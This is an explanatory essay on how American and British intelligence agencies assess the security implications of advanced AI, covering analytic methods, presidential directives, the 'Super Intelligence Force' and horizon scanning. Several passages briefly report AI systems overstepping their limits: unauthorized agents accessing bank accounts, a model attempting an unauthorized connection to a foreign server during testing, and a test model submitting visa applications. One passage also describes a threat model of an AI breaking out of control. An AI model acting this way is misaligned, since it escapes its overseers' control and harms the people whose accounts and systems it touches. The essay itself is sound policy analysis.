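# How Governments Use Intelligence Analysis to Assess the Security Implications of Advanced AI

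## What intelligence agencies do when they assess a technology

Analysts write intelligence assessments to give decision-makers a reasoned judgment about a threat or development when the evidence is incomplete. These assessments often concern a technology. During the Cold War, American leaders wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how far they could fly. Today leaders ask their agencies what the most advanced artificial intelligence systems can do, who has them, what will come next, and what this means for national security. American and British agencies publish more than most, so the public record of this work comes largely from them.

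The US practice of answering such questions with formal forecasts took shape in 1950, after North Korea's invasion of the South surprised Washington. President Truman had just put Walter Bedell Smith in charge of the CIA, and Smith brought in Sherman Kent to help run an Office of National Estimates, which Kent soon led. According to *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the office, the office's job was to anticipate events as well as analyze them. Technology added to the urgency. Kent argued that atomic energy, and the certainty that other countries would soon master it, gave intelligence a new importance.

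### The intelligence cycle

Agencies describe their routine as the intelligence cycle, a term Robert Glass and Philip Davidson introduced in a 1948 book for military commanders. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. British and NATO doctrine has four because it treats analysis as part of processing. *JDP 2-00* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main publication on intelligence, treats this as only a difference of emphasis.

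Direction means choosing the questions. A leader's question is usually too broad to guide collection, so staff break it into narrower ones. In a military example from *JDP 2-00*, "where will the enemy attack from?" becomes a question about what equipment the enemy has for crossing the river on the eastern flank. For AI, staff might start with whether a country can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. They might end up asking how many advanced chips a particular company has installed and whether it has enough electricity on site to run them.

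The next step is collection. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, lists six sources in *What is Intelligence?*: intercepted signals, imagery, physical measurements of a target, human sources, published material, and geospatial analysis of activity on the ground. Their usefulness for assessing AI varies considerably. A satellite can photograph a data center under construction, and a research paper can reveal a training method, but getting a company's unpublished test results probably requires a human source, an intercept, or the company's cooperation. Agencies then process the raw material into usable form, for example by translating documents or decrypting messages.

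Analysts work out what the material means. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, uses a jigsaw to explain the difference between analysis and assessment. Analysis fits the pieces together, while assessment describes the whole picture, even when some pieces are missing, and explains why it matters to the reader. For example, analysts might count an organisation's chips as part of their analysis, then judge in their assessment that it could train a model good enough to threaten bank networks within a year.

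Intelligence agencies disseminate their assessments to the people they call customers. In the US, these are the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress.

In practice the steps overlap. Analysts find a gap and send collectors back for more, and a first answer often leads to a better question. Critics have noted that the real process is much more chaotic than the diagram, and even *JDP 2-00* describes all the activities as running at the same time. With a technology that changes quickly, going back to earlier steps probably matters more than the order of the steps, since the question a minister asked in spring may be the wrong one by autumn.

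### Scans, estimates and warnings

In a horizon scan, analysts search systematically for early signs of developments that could matter later, without starting from a specific question. Much of what they list may come to nothing. Agencies rarely publish their scans on AI, so the nearest public examples come from elsewhere. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the research organization RAND, described to a US Senate subcommittee five problems that could arise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. He said AGI might produce a sudden decisive weapon, shift the military balance as armed forces adopt it, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, or act independently in world affairs. The race to build it might also cause instability. Mitre gave no probability for any of the five,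 and a scan does not need them because its purpose is breadth. Members of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence later made the case for this kind of work in a report warning that a failure of imagination about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster akin to 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

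In an estimate, analysts start from a question and commit to an answer about the future. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. The official 2007 definition, reproduced in the Fabius Maximus blog post *About intelligence agencies*, describes these documents as the agencies' most authoritative written judgments, concerned mainly with how events are likely to unfold. Most remain classified. The most similar document published regularly is the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA), an unclassified report on threats to the country. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the US as global leader by 2030.

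Intelligence agencies issue warnings to alert leaders to a serious threat or change while they can still adjust policy, plans or spending. In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies issued one about AI and hacking. Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that the agencies expected AI models to be capable, within months, of major cyberattacks that could overwhelm government and business defenses.

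These products fail in different ways, so holding them to one standard is unfair. A scan can be useful even if many of its entries come to nothing, but it fails seriously if it omits a development that then occurs. An estimate fails when it turns out to be wrong or is worded too vaguely to check. A warning can be correct and still fail because nobody acted on it. In practice, the products overlap. The agencies present the ATA, which is mostly a set of estimates, as a contribution to strategic warning too.

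### Capability and intent

Most threat judgments combine what an actor can do with what it wants to do. In the foreword to the 2026 ATA, the agencies describe their role as giving early notice of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities", and their assessment of Iran's hackers shows why they treat the two separately. They judged that Iran persistently intends to attack US networks, but also observed that in 2025 it had struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks or to respond in kind. Readers need both findings to avoid overestimating or underestimating the danger.

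Capabilities are usually easier to assess than intentions, because weapons and factories leave physical traces. Intentions can't be observed directly and can change quickly. They have always been exceptionally difficult to determine, according to *JDP 2-00*, and unconventional tactics now make capabilities harder to judge as well.

AI makes the distinction even harder to draw. A model that finds software flaws for an owner who wants to fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker, so analysts can learn little about anyone's plans by measuring its skill. Incidents can be just as ambiguous. In a letter of November 17, 2026 to the Director of National Intelligence, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) described banks confronting unauthorized AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had accessed customer accounts. In some cases the banks could not tell whether a customer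 had sent the agent or whether it was rogue. The letter also cited a security test by researchers at Cohere, an AI company, in which a Chinese-developed Qwen model attempted an unauthorized connection to a server in China. The letter added that this does not establish deliberate malice. If an AI system ever became an independent player, which Mitre considers possible, analysts would also have to assess the system's own intent.

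### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence writers distinguish secrets, which are facts that somebody knows and conceals, from mysteries, which are outcomes that nobody yet knows. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, quoted in geopolitic.ro (2024), treated the difference as a built-in limitation of intelligence, which can uncover secrets but cannot turn a mystery into a secret. An enemy's order of battle is knowable, but how a leader would react in certain circumstances "can only be judged".

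Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, makes nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but calls Butler's secrets puzzles. The number of warheads on Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the US spent billions of dollars on satellites and other collection systems to solve such puzzles. A mystery has no answer to find because it depends on the future interaction of many factors. Analysts can only frame it by identifying the critical factors and asking how they have interacted before. More information helps with a puzzle but may make a mystery worse. For example, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored because there were too many other threat scenarios.

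Treverton uses Iraq as an example of a harmful failure to tell a mystery from a puzzle. US agencies treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle about technical details, and got the answer wrong. He suggests that if they had treated the weapons as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than he feared the US, and so had a reason to boast of weapons he didn't have.

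In AI, the size of a lab's cluster, the set of linked chips on which it trains its models, is a secret. The lab's engineers know it, its suppliers and electricity company could make a good guess, and an agency with competent collection can find it out. When AI will automate AI research is largely a mystery. Even a spy in the lab director's office could learn only the director's guess, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has run, money that investors have not yet committed, whether present methods keep working, and what governments do in the meantime.

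The forecast is largely a mystery, but parts of it are secrets that analysts can collect. A lab knows how much of its code AI writes today and how quickly its unreleased models are improving. Analysts who collect those facts can narrow the forecast, much as military staff break a commander's broad question into smaller ones. But a date derived from a precise count of chips can seem more precise than it is. Customers encourage this false precision. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, observes that much of what policymakers ask of analysts amounts to a request to be told what is going to happen.

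### Who does the work

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists 18 member organizations, led by the Director of National Intelligence. Under the Director, the National Intelligence Council works with all of them to produce common judgments, including the ATA. The CIA recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis from every kind of evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts signals. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) serves the military, and its director also manages collection by physical measurement. Any of these organizations may hold some of the evidence needed to answer a question about AI, so someone has to combine what they have.

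Since October 2026, the Director, Jay Clayton, has had a second job. President Trump chose him to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. This arrangement leaves fewer steps between an intelligence judgment and a policy decision, but it also puts one person in charge of both the assessments and the policy they are supposed to inform. Intelligence services have traditionally tried to keep those roles separate, for fear that analysts will shade their findings to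 suit the policy.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation drafts most national assessments. Senior officials from across government then review and endorse them in the Joint Intelligence Committee, so that ministers receive one agreed view. The organisation's recruitment notice *Principal Intelligence Analyst, Science & Technology* describes a job writing assessments on AI, quantum technology, space and engineering biology, some of them for the Prime Minister. The analyst would also cover a region of the world. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, does comparable work for the armed forces. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes advice on cyber threats for businesses and the public.

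Testing AI models is a separate job from intelligence analysis. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, often with the developer's cooperation. A tester can report that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network. Intelligence analysts treat that result as one piece of evidence when they assess whether a hostile state has such a model and against whom it would use it.

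### Why AI is an unusual target

These institutions developed to watch foreign states and are poorly suited to assessing AI. One problem, in Mitre's words, is that "it's not being developed by government". Private companies lead the field, and many of the leading ones are American. The most important facts about frontier AI may therefore be held by a company in San Francisco, and the law restricts what foreign-intelligence agencies may collect there. Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million top programmers. In that scenario, the government learns of the capability from the company. The problem also affects assessments of rivals, because estimating how far China trails the US requires figures for both countries, and private companies hold the American ones.

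AI also has many uses, unlike a missile. The ATA mentions targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis itself. An agency must therefore decide whether to treat AI as a separate subject or as part of all its other subjects. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein concludes that US agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. He thinks they are basically right, and he is openly scornful of talk about human extinction. If so, the cyber analysts can cover AI hacking and the terrorism analysts can cover terrorists who use chatbots. That division of labor should work well for familiar dangers, but much less well for Mitre's independent AI player, which no existing desk would cover. The Joint Intelligence Organisation tries to combine the two approaches. Its technology analysts write their own assessments and are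 also expected to get technology into their colleagues' regional and economic work.

Intelligence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Unlike a count of missile silos, a description of the best AI model does not keep most of its value for a year. The 2026 ATA uses information available as of March 14 and looks mainly one year ahead. The alliance of agencies issued its warning about AI and hacking that June. That October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and governments and companies shut down sites to install fixes.

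By late 2026 the most capable models work as agents that write code, operate other software and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can find weaknesses in software and help attackers exploit them faster than many organizations can respond, because testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. The danger a model poses therefore depends partly on how quickly its potential victims can repair their systems, so analysts cannot assess it by studying the model alone.

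## Deciding which questions to ask, and who may answer them

The question "Is advanced AI a threat?" is too vague for an intelligence agency to investigate. It specifies no country, capability or date, so analysts could defend almost any answer and nobody could later show that they were wrong. Staff make the question usable by adding those details. For example, they might ask, "Could Iranian hackers, by the end of 2027, use an AI agent to break into a well-defended American power company without expert help?" That is still hard to answer, but collectors know where to look for evidence, and somebody can check the answer in 2028.

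The broad worry about advanced AI breaks down into roughly five questions: who has which capability, when the next one will arrive, what it would change militarily or economically, who could steal or misuse it, and whether its makers can control it.

These questions need different people to answer them. Whether a Chinese lab has a model that finds unknown software flaws is a secret that spies and intercepts could uncover. When the next capability will arrive is largely a mystery, so the answer should be a range of dates with probabilities. Military effects depend heavily on who can put a model to use. An army with a mediocre model in every headquarters may gain more than one whose excellent model never leaves a pilot program, so analysts need help from military planners on this question, and from economists on trade and growth. Model theft involves a foreign intelligence service and, usually,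 an American company. An agency that watches only the foreign service will learn who wants the model, but not how well the company protects it.

Control is the most awkward question for an intelligence agency because most of the evidence is in the developer's test logs and there may be no adversary.

### Mitre's five problems as a list of questions

Each of the five problems that Mitre described to the Senate suggests something for analysts to find out.

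His "wonder weapon" is a capability that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. He imagined a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defenses that its owner could launch "a splendid first cyber strike". Such a strike works only while the other side lacks a defense, so analysts would have to judge how far one rival is ahead of the other.

The shift in military power would be slower. Mitre expected it to show up in basic contests of warfare between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and centralized and decentralized command. If AI made submarines easy to find, for example, countries that rely on hiding their missiles at sea would lose some of their security. Analysts following such a change have to track which armed forces adopt AI at scale, as well as which labs build it.

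Mitre's "malicious mentor" is an AI that explains to a non-expert the specific steps in making a dangerous weapon and puts them in context. The useful question is how much further a novice gets with the model than without it, and testers are better placed than spies to answer it. His independent actor, an AI that can program well enough to "break out of the box" and operate across the internet, raises the question of whether people can control it.

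The last problem is the race for superiority, which Mitre feared could trigger a conflict instead of deterring one. Assessments can add to that danger, because an estimate that a rival is about to pull ahead gives leaders a reason to hurry even if it is wrong.

The list is a good prompt for thinking but would make poor instructions for collectors, because it contains no dates or thresholds. It has no separate entry for theft, although the ease of stealing a model largely determines how long any first-mover advantage lasts. The list also depends on AGI, which people define differently and which some of the dangers don't require. A system useful only for hacking could still be a wonder weapon. Agencies would do better to ask about particular capabilities than to wait for a lab to announce AGI.

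Mitre also told the senators that officials, particularly in national security, should understand the current technology, experiment with it on suitable networks with enough computing power, and give it to the people who would use it. He said they should also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or China unexpectedly getting ahead. Planning of this kind is a good way to choose questions, because officials can see which answers would change what the government does, and collectors needn't spend time on the rest.

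### What presidents have told the agencies to study

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), Biden (2024) gave the agencies their first broad instructions on the subject. He wanted them to use AI for national security while keeping it safe, secure and trustworthy. He also ordered a review of intelligence priorities to help them better identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also called for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

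On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. In Section 4(e), which covers assessment, Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", as well as foreign uses of AI, and foreign governance and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. He also told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies on these threats, including sharing the DNI's findings where appropriate.

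This mandate is very wide because the directive defines the "AI technology stack" as everything from chips, servers and networking through data and models to finished applications. Section 4(e) treats all of it as important but sets no priorities, so an analyst can't tell from it whether to work first on a Chinese chip factory or a Chinese coding model. Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many of the directive's other tasks but none for this one. He also promised a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days, which may contain more specific questions.

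*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives two former officials' differing views on how much the new directive changed. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change despite the criticism of Biden. Nguyen, formerly the intelligence community's most senior cyber analyst, pointed to a difference in who tests models. The Biden administration had frontier models tested through a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and companies took part voluntarily. Trump's directive moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract.

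Biden's memorandum listed the Secretary of Commerce among its addressees and Trump's did not, which fits Nguyen's reading. Yet Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department still manages voluntary reviews of new models, and that officials had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A separate executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, covers the secure deployment of frontier models.

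Congress told the defense department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to consider AI systems more advanced than today's, including AGI. Such a committee can ask what the armed forces should prepare for, but it still needs someone else to tell it what AI companies have built.

### Who can supply the American half

Section 4(e) covers foreign AI. The most capable models are American, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not direct the DNI to assess them. In section 4(c), Trump did order partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and better security at data centers. One purpose is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The partnerships serve to protect American technology. An agency would learn a good deal about a company's models as a by-product,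 but only if the company agreed to take part.

Agencies can't simply fill the gap by spying. Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Inside the country, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. The CIA also has no police or subpoena powers. These rules exist because of past abuses, and few people in Washington would want to relax them to let the CIA read an American software company's email.

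The same order allows agencies to use public information and information that a company consents to provide. But the agencies have no way to make a reluctant company answer, or to check the answer of a company that has an interest in looking stronger, safer or further ahead than it is.

This matters most for a net assessment, which compares a country's own capabilities with a rival's. Analysts need figures for both sides that measure the same thing at about the same time. Suppose the best Chinese model on the market performs as well as an American model released six months earlier. The public gap is six months. But labs on both sides may hold stronger models that they have not released. If the American lab's unreleased model is four months ahead of its public one, and the Chinese lab's is one month ahead, then:

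actual gap = public gap + American hidden lead − Chinese hidden lead = 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 months

The numbers are invented, but they show how better spying on one side alone can make the comparison less accurate. An agency that penetrated the Chinese lab perfectly but knew nothing about the American one would add only the Chinese correction. It would report a gap of five months, which is further from the truth than the six months anyone could have worked out from public models.

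For each part of a comparison, the lawful sources on the two sides look roughly like this:

| Part of the comparison | Foreign side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| What the best models can do | Tests of published models; human sources and intercepts for the rest | Voluntary reviews in the Commerce Department; tests by agencies that buy the models |
| Computing power | Imagery, trade records, human sources | Public filings and what companies choose to share |
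| How fast labs are improving | Human sources and intercepts | The companies, almost alone |
| Military use | CIA and DIA | The defense department |
| Protection against theft | Reporting on foreign spies' targets and methods | Section 4(c) partnerships; FBI investigations |

The weakest cell is the one on how fast American labs are improving. Their pace affects when the next capability will arrive, particularly if AI is speeding up the research, but only the companies have good data on it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose AI's role in developing new models. This requirement would supply part of the data on American labs without any spying. It would probably work best if the reports went to a civilian department, which could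 pass a summary to the analysts.

Relations between government and companies also affect what the companies volunteer. Nguyen recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The grounds for a waiver include testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence, so a company could lose its other government work and still be a source for analysts, if it were willing.

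Someone still has to combine the two halves. *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, proposes giving that job to the National Intelligence Council, which would write net assessments of key technology trends with the DNI's office for economic security. SCSP complained that agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats. The council is a sensible choice because it already reconciles the views of many agencies, though it would still depend on others for the American figures.

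### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DNI), has the best chance of seeing both halves because he also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune.

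Clayton's remit is broad. He said the task force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). That period began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and ends on February 12, 2027.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force decided at its first official meeting to have the president's science advisers study the dangers of AI and report back. The advisers are to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and "model control and accountability". Members discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which AI labs give the government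 early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

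That case would fit badly into an ordinary intelligence agency's work. It involved an American company's model and no obvious foreign actor, so section 4(e) would not have covered it. The reporting system could regularly give the government facts about whether developers control their systems, the question on which it has had the least evidence of its own. But the companies will decide what to report, at least while the system relies on a voluntary accord.

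### Assessment and policy in the same hands

There is a good case for Clayton's double role. Intelligence is more useful when analysts know which decisions are coming, and as head of the task force he knows this before almost anyone. If the task force is weighing whether to require incident reports, he can ask the agencies that week how often foreign spies have got into AI labs. He also receives both the information companies agree to share and the foreign intelligence he is entitled to see, which few other officials do. Because AI can change within months, delays in passing questions between offices may matter a good deal.

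The administration also needs someone to settle its internal disagreements. Curi described Bessent and Wiles as quietly encouraging some oversight, while Michael and the technology investor David Sacks were wary of anything that might slow model development. A DNI is used to getting rival agencies to agree on a text. Gold reported in mid-October that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far.

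The case against is that the analysis may become less objective now that Clayton is also a policymaker. The 2004 law that created his post calls for national intelligence that is objective and "independent of political considerations". Sherman Kent had argued decades earlier that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to get guidance from them, but not so close that they lose their objectivity.

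The task force also began with some of its conclusions already set. Kupor told Curi that Trump's orders are not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. "We need to win," he said. If analysts then concluded that China is further behind than officials believed, the finding would weaken an argument against regulation that people on the task force have been making. A finding that a company can't reliably control its newest model would reflect badly on an accord whose working group the analysts' own chief helps to run. Analysts could soften such findings without being told to, because they know which positions their boss has defended. Pressure could also lead them to exaggerate a danger that would justify more power for the task force.

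Even if the analysts resist pressure, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence or the policy came first when a judgment supports the policy of the person who signed it. Trust was already low. In July 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he would vote against Clayton's confirmation because his testimony had been disappointing, according to CBS News' *Mark Warner says he will vote against Trump pick Jay Clayton* (2026). Before Clayton was appointed to the task force, Horowitz had questioned whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Companies may also become more guarded, because the official who asks them to report their failures promptly also helps decide what happens to them afterwards and oversees the spy agencies.

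On balance the arrangement looks unwise, though not disastrous. Clayton could have most of the same access and speed as a member of the task force, with someone else as chair. He would see the same papers and hear the same questions, but his reputation would depend less on the recommendations. Asking the science advisers to write the risk report provides some separation, but they too serve the president. A better safeguard would be for the National Intelligence Council to write its own net assessment of AI, record any agency's dissent in the text, and give the assessment to the intelligence committees in Congress before the task force settles its advice.

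No public evidence shows that the double role has biased a judgment so far, but two months is too short to expect any. Readers of the next Annual Threat Assessment can make a rough check by comparing what the agencies write about China's progress and the control of AI with what the task force has recommended by then, to see whether the two ever conflict.

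## Scanning for early signs of important AI developments

A list of questions covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of, so agencies use horizon scans to look for the rest. Governments have published good instructions for doing this. Their published foresight on AI has usually been right about the direction of change but vague or slow about its timing.

### Following one signal through a scan

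*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, contains the fullest public instructions for this kind of scanning. The office wrote them for policy officials, so an intelligence team has to add steps such as removing duplicates and handing the results to analysts.

In an invented example set in January 2025, a British team comes across a research paper reporting that an AI agent found a previously unknown flaw in widely used open-source software.

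The team should already have a scoping question, which sets the limits of the search. In the toolkit's example, officials who ask about the future of the car are likely to miss wider changes that they would notice if they asked about the future of mobility. Similarly, a team that asked about "the future of hacking tools" would find the paper but might ignore a hospital that can't update its equipment. This team asks, "How could AI change the security of Britain's essential services by 2035?" The toolkit recommends looking 10 or 20 years ahead, or more. With AI, it would be sensible to ask about the next 12 months as well.

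Next the team recruits up to ten scanners from different backgrounds and agrees on where to look. The toolkit suggests going beyond the organisation's usual reading, to foreign newspapers, trade journals, social media and other people's scans. For AI, the obvious sources are research papers, patents, funding rounds, job advertisements and new models. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, and AI can change a lot in that time. Job advertisements appear much earlier, but they show only what a company hopes to do.

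Each scanner writes one page a week about a signal, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question being studied and why it seems important. Ten scanners produce 60 pages in six weeks. Suppose nine of those pages are about AI that finds software flaws. One covers a research paper, and five cover news stories and blog posts that repeat it. The remaining three cover a start-up's funding round, a foreign security company's advertisement for engineers to train models on attack code, and a free new model that writes code better than the previous version.

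After merging the duplicates, the team has four independent signals. Without this step, it would have mistaken one university's publicity for a trend. The toolkit also advises scanners to read original sources. In this case, the paper shows that the researchers gave the agent the software's source code and checked each flaw themselves, which the news stories left out.

The team then sorts the signals into clusters. The standard categories are political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. These would put the paper under technology and the funding round under economics. But according to the toolkit, themes that emerge from the scans are often more interesting, so the team groups all four signals with two pages that had seemed unrelated, one about the hospital with the old equipment and one about how slowly water companies install software fixes. The cluster is now about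 whether defenders can repair flaws as fast as machines find them, a much better subject than "hacking tools".

At a workshop, the team places each cluster on a grid of likelihood and impact and picks four to eight for its report. In early 2025 a reasonable team might have rated this cluster high on impact but low on likelihood. It would still qualify, because teams using the toolkit are supposed to include unlikely developments that would have a large impact. A second grid plots importance against certainty. Officials should act on important developments that are certain and do more research on those that are uncertain, like this one.

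Outside experts then challenge the item. A professional hacker objects that the flaw was easy to find. An AI researcher replies that the previous year's models couldn't have found it, and the hospital's IT manager points out that even an easy flaw matters if the hospital needs four months to fix it. The team keeps the item and estimates that the problem could arrive sooner than it first thought.

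Finally, the team sends the cyber analysts a one-page note that ends with a question: "Which foreign groups are training models on attack code, and by the end of 2026 could any of them find flaws faster than British hospitals can fix them?" The analysts can send the question to collectors and choose indicators to watch. A team that did all this in January 2025 would have been about 17 months ahead of the alliance of intelligence agencies' June 2026 warning on AI and hacking.

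The weak point in scanning is the handover to analysts, because even a good scan achieves very little if no analyst takes up its findings. The Government Office for Science therefore recommends planning how to use the results before the scan begins and involving decision-makers throughout. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also cautions that the people scanning may leave out important information because of their own biases.

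### What expert panels miss

One common check on those biases is a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously, so junior experts can contradict senior ones without embarrassment. The toolkit suggests a panel of 12 to 16. In the first round, each expert offers about ten ideas, and the organisers group similar ones. In the second, each expert picks a top ten. The organisers then send back roughly the most popular 40%, and the experts score these out of ten for importance.

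Averaging is the simplest way to combine the scores, but it can hide the result most useful for warning. Suppose four of twelve experts score AI flaw-finding at 10 and the other eight score it at 2. The mean is about 4.7, so an item that everyone scores at 5 would rank higher. Yet a third of the panel thinks flaw-finding is extremely important, and someone should find out what they know. The toolkit partly addresses this problem by advising organisers not to report only the top scores, because a low-scoring issue may need more research or become controversial later.

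Delphi is also slow. The toolkit recommends allowing three to six months, so a panel on AI that began in January could report in July on models that developers had already replaced. The UK's Food Standards Agency used the findings of an exercise on the food system to focus its research for two years, but few findings about AI would stay useful for that long. Anonymity also won't prevent groupthink if all the experts come from the same few laboratories.

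### Reading the scientific literature by machine

Two American studies pointed out the limits of occasional expert panels well before the current AI boom. *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), written by a National Academies committee for the Defense Intelligence Agency, recommended that analysts who warn about technology build lasting relationships with scientists in universities and industry, and that they start from the military capabilities a new technology might threaten rather than from a list of fashionable technologies. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, published by a later committee as two reports in 2009 and 2010, recommended a forecasting system that runs continuously, combines several methods, and is open to people of many countries, languages and ages, because a panel of senior American scientists shares too many assumptions.

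The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried to automate part of this scanning through a program called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). Murdick (2010), in *FUSE*, presented the plan to prospective researchers, and ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011) announced the start of the program that September. According to IARPA's *FUSE*, identifying new technical capabilities took a lot of expert time, was hard to audit for bias, and involved little systematic checking against real events.

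The idea was to have software continuously read scientific papers and patents and look for patterns that precede a technology's rise. For example, a new term might spread from one research group to several, then to other fields, and then into patents. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012), the defence company BAE Systems led one of the teams, which included Brandeis University, New York University, the firm 1790 Analytics and Rensselaer. *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues, 2014) describes work on giving users a readable account of how the software had reached each forecast. Analysts need such an account to defend a warning to a minister, because it isn't enough to say that the software produced it.

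IARPA then built another program, ForeST, on FUSE and its earlier research into forecasting tournaments. ForeST researchers worked on turning signals from papers and patents into forecasting questions, and ran a public tournament called SciCast in which experts bet on the answers. This division of labor is sensible because software can read far more papers than people can, but people are better at judging whether a trend matters. Before relying on such a system, an agency would want to know how many technologies it flagged early, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised. IARPA's decision to build on FUSE suggests that it saw value in the program, but doesn't provide those counts.

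FUSE also depended on important work appearing in public, which was a fair assumption for much of AI in 2011. Today the leading companies keep many of their methods and their best unreleased models private, so a major advance may leave less trace in the literature than a minor one. Developers can also make a much better model by using known methods with more computing power, which may produce no new scientific vocabulary for the software to detect.

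### Comparing the forecasts with what followed

The best-known American foresight document is ODNI's *Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2021. The council expected AI to change almost every industry, disrupt jobs, bring strong military advantages to countries that adopted it, and give authoritarian governments more power to monitor their people. It also observed that the time needed to develop and deploy a technology was shrinking from decades to years, and all of these judgments have held up well.

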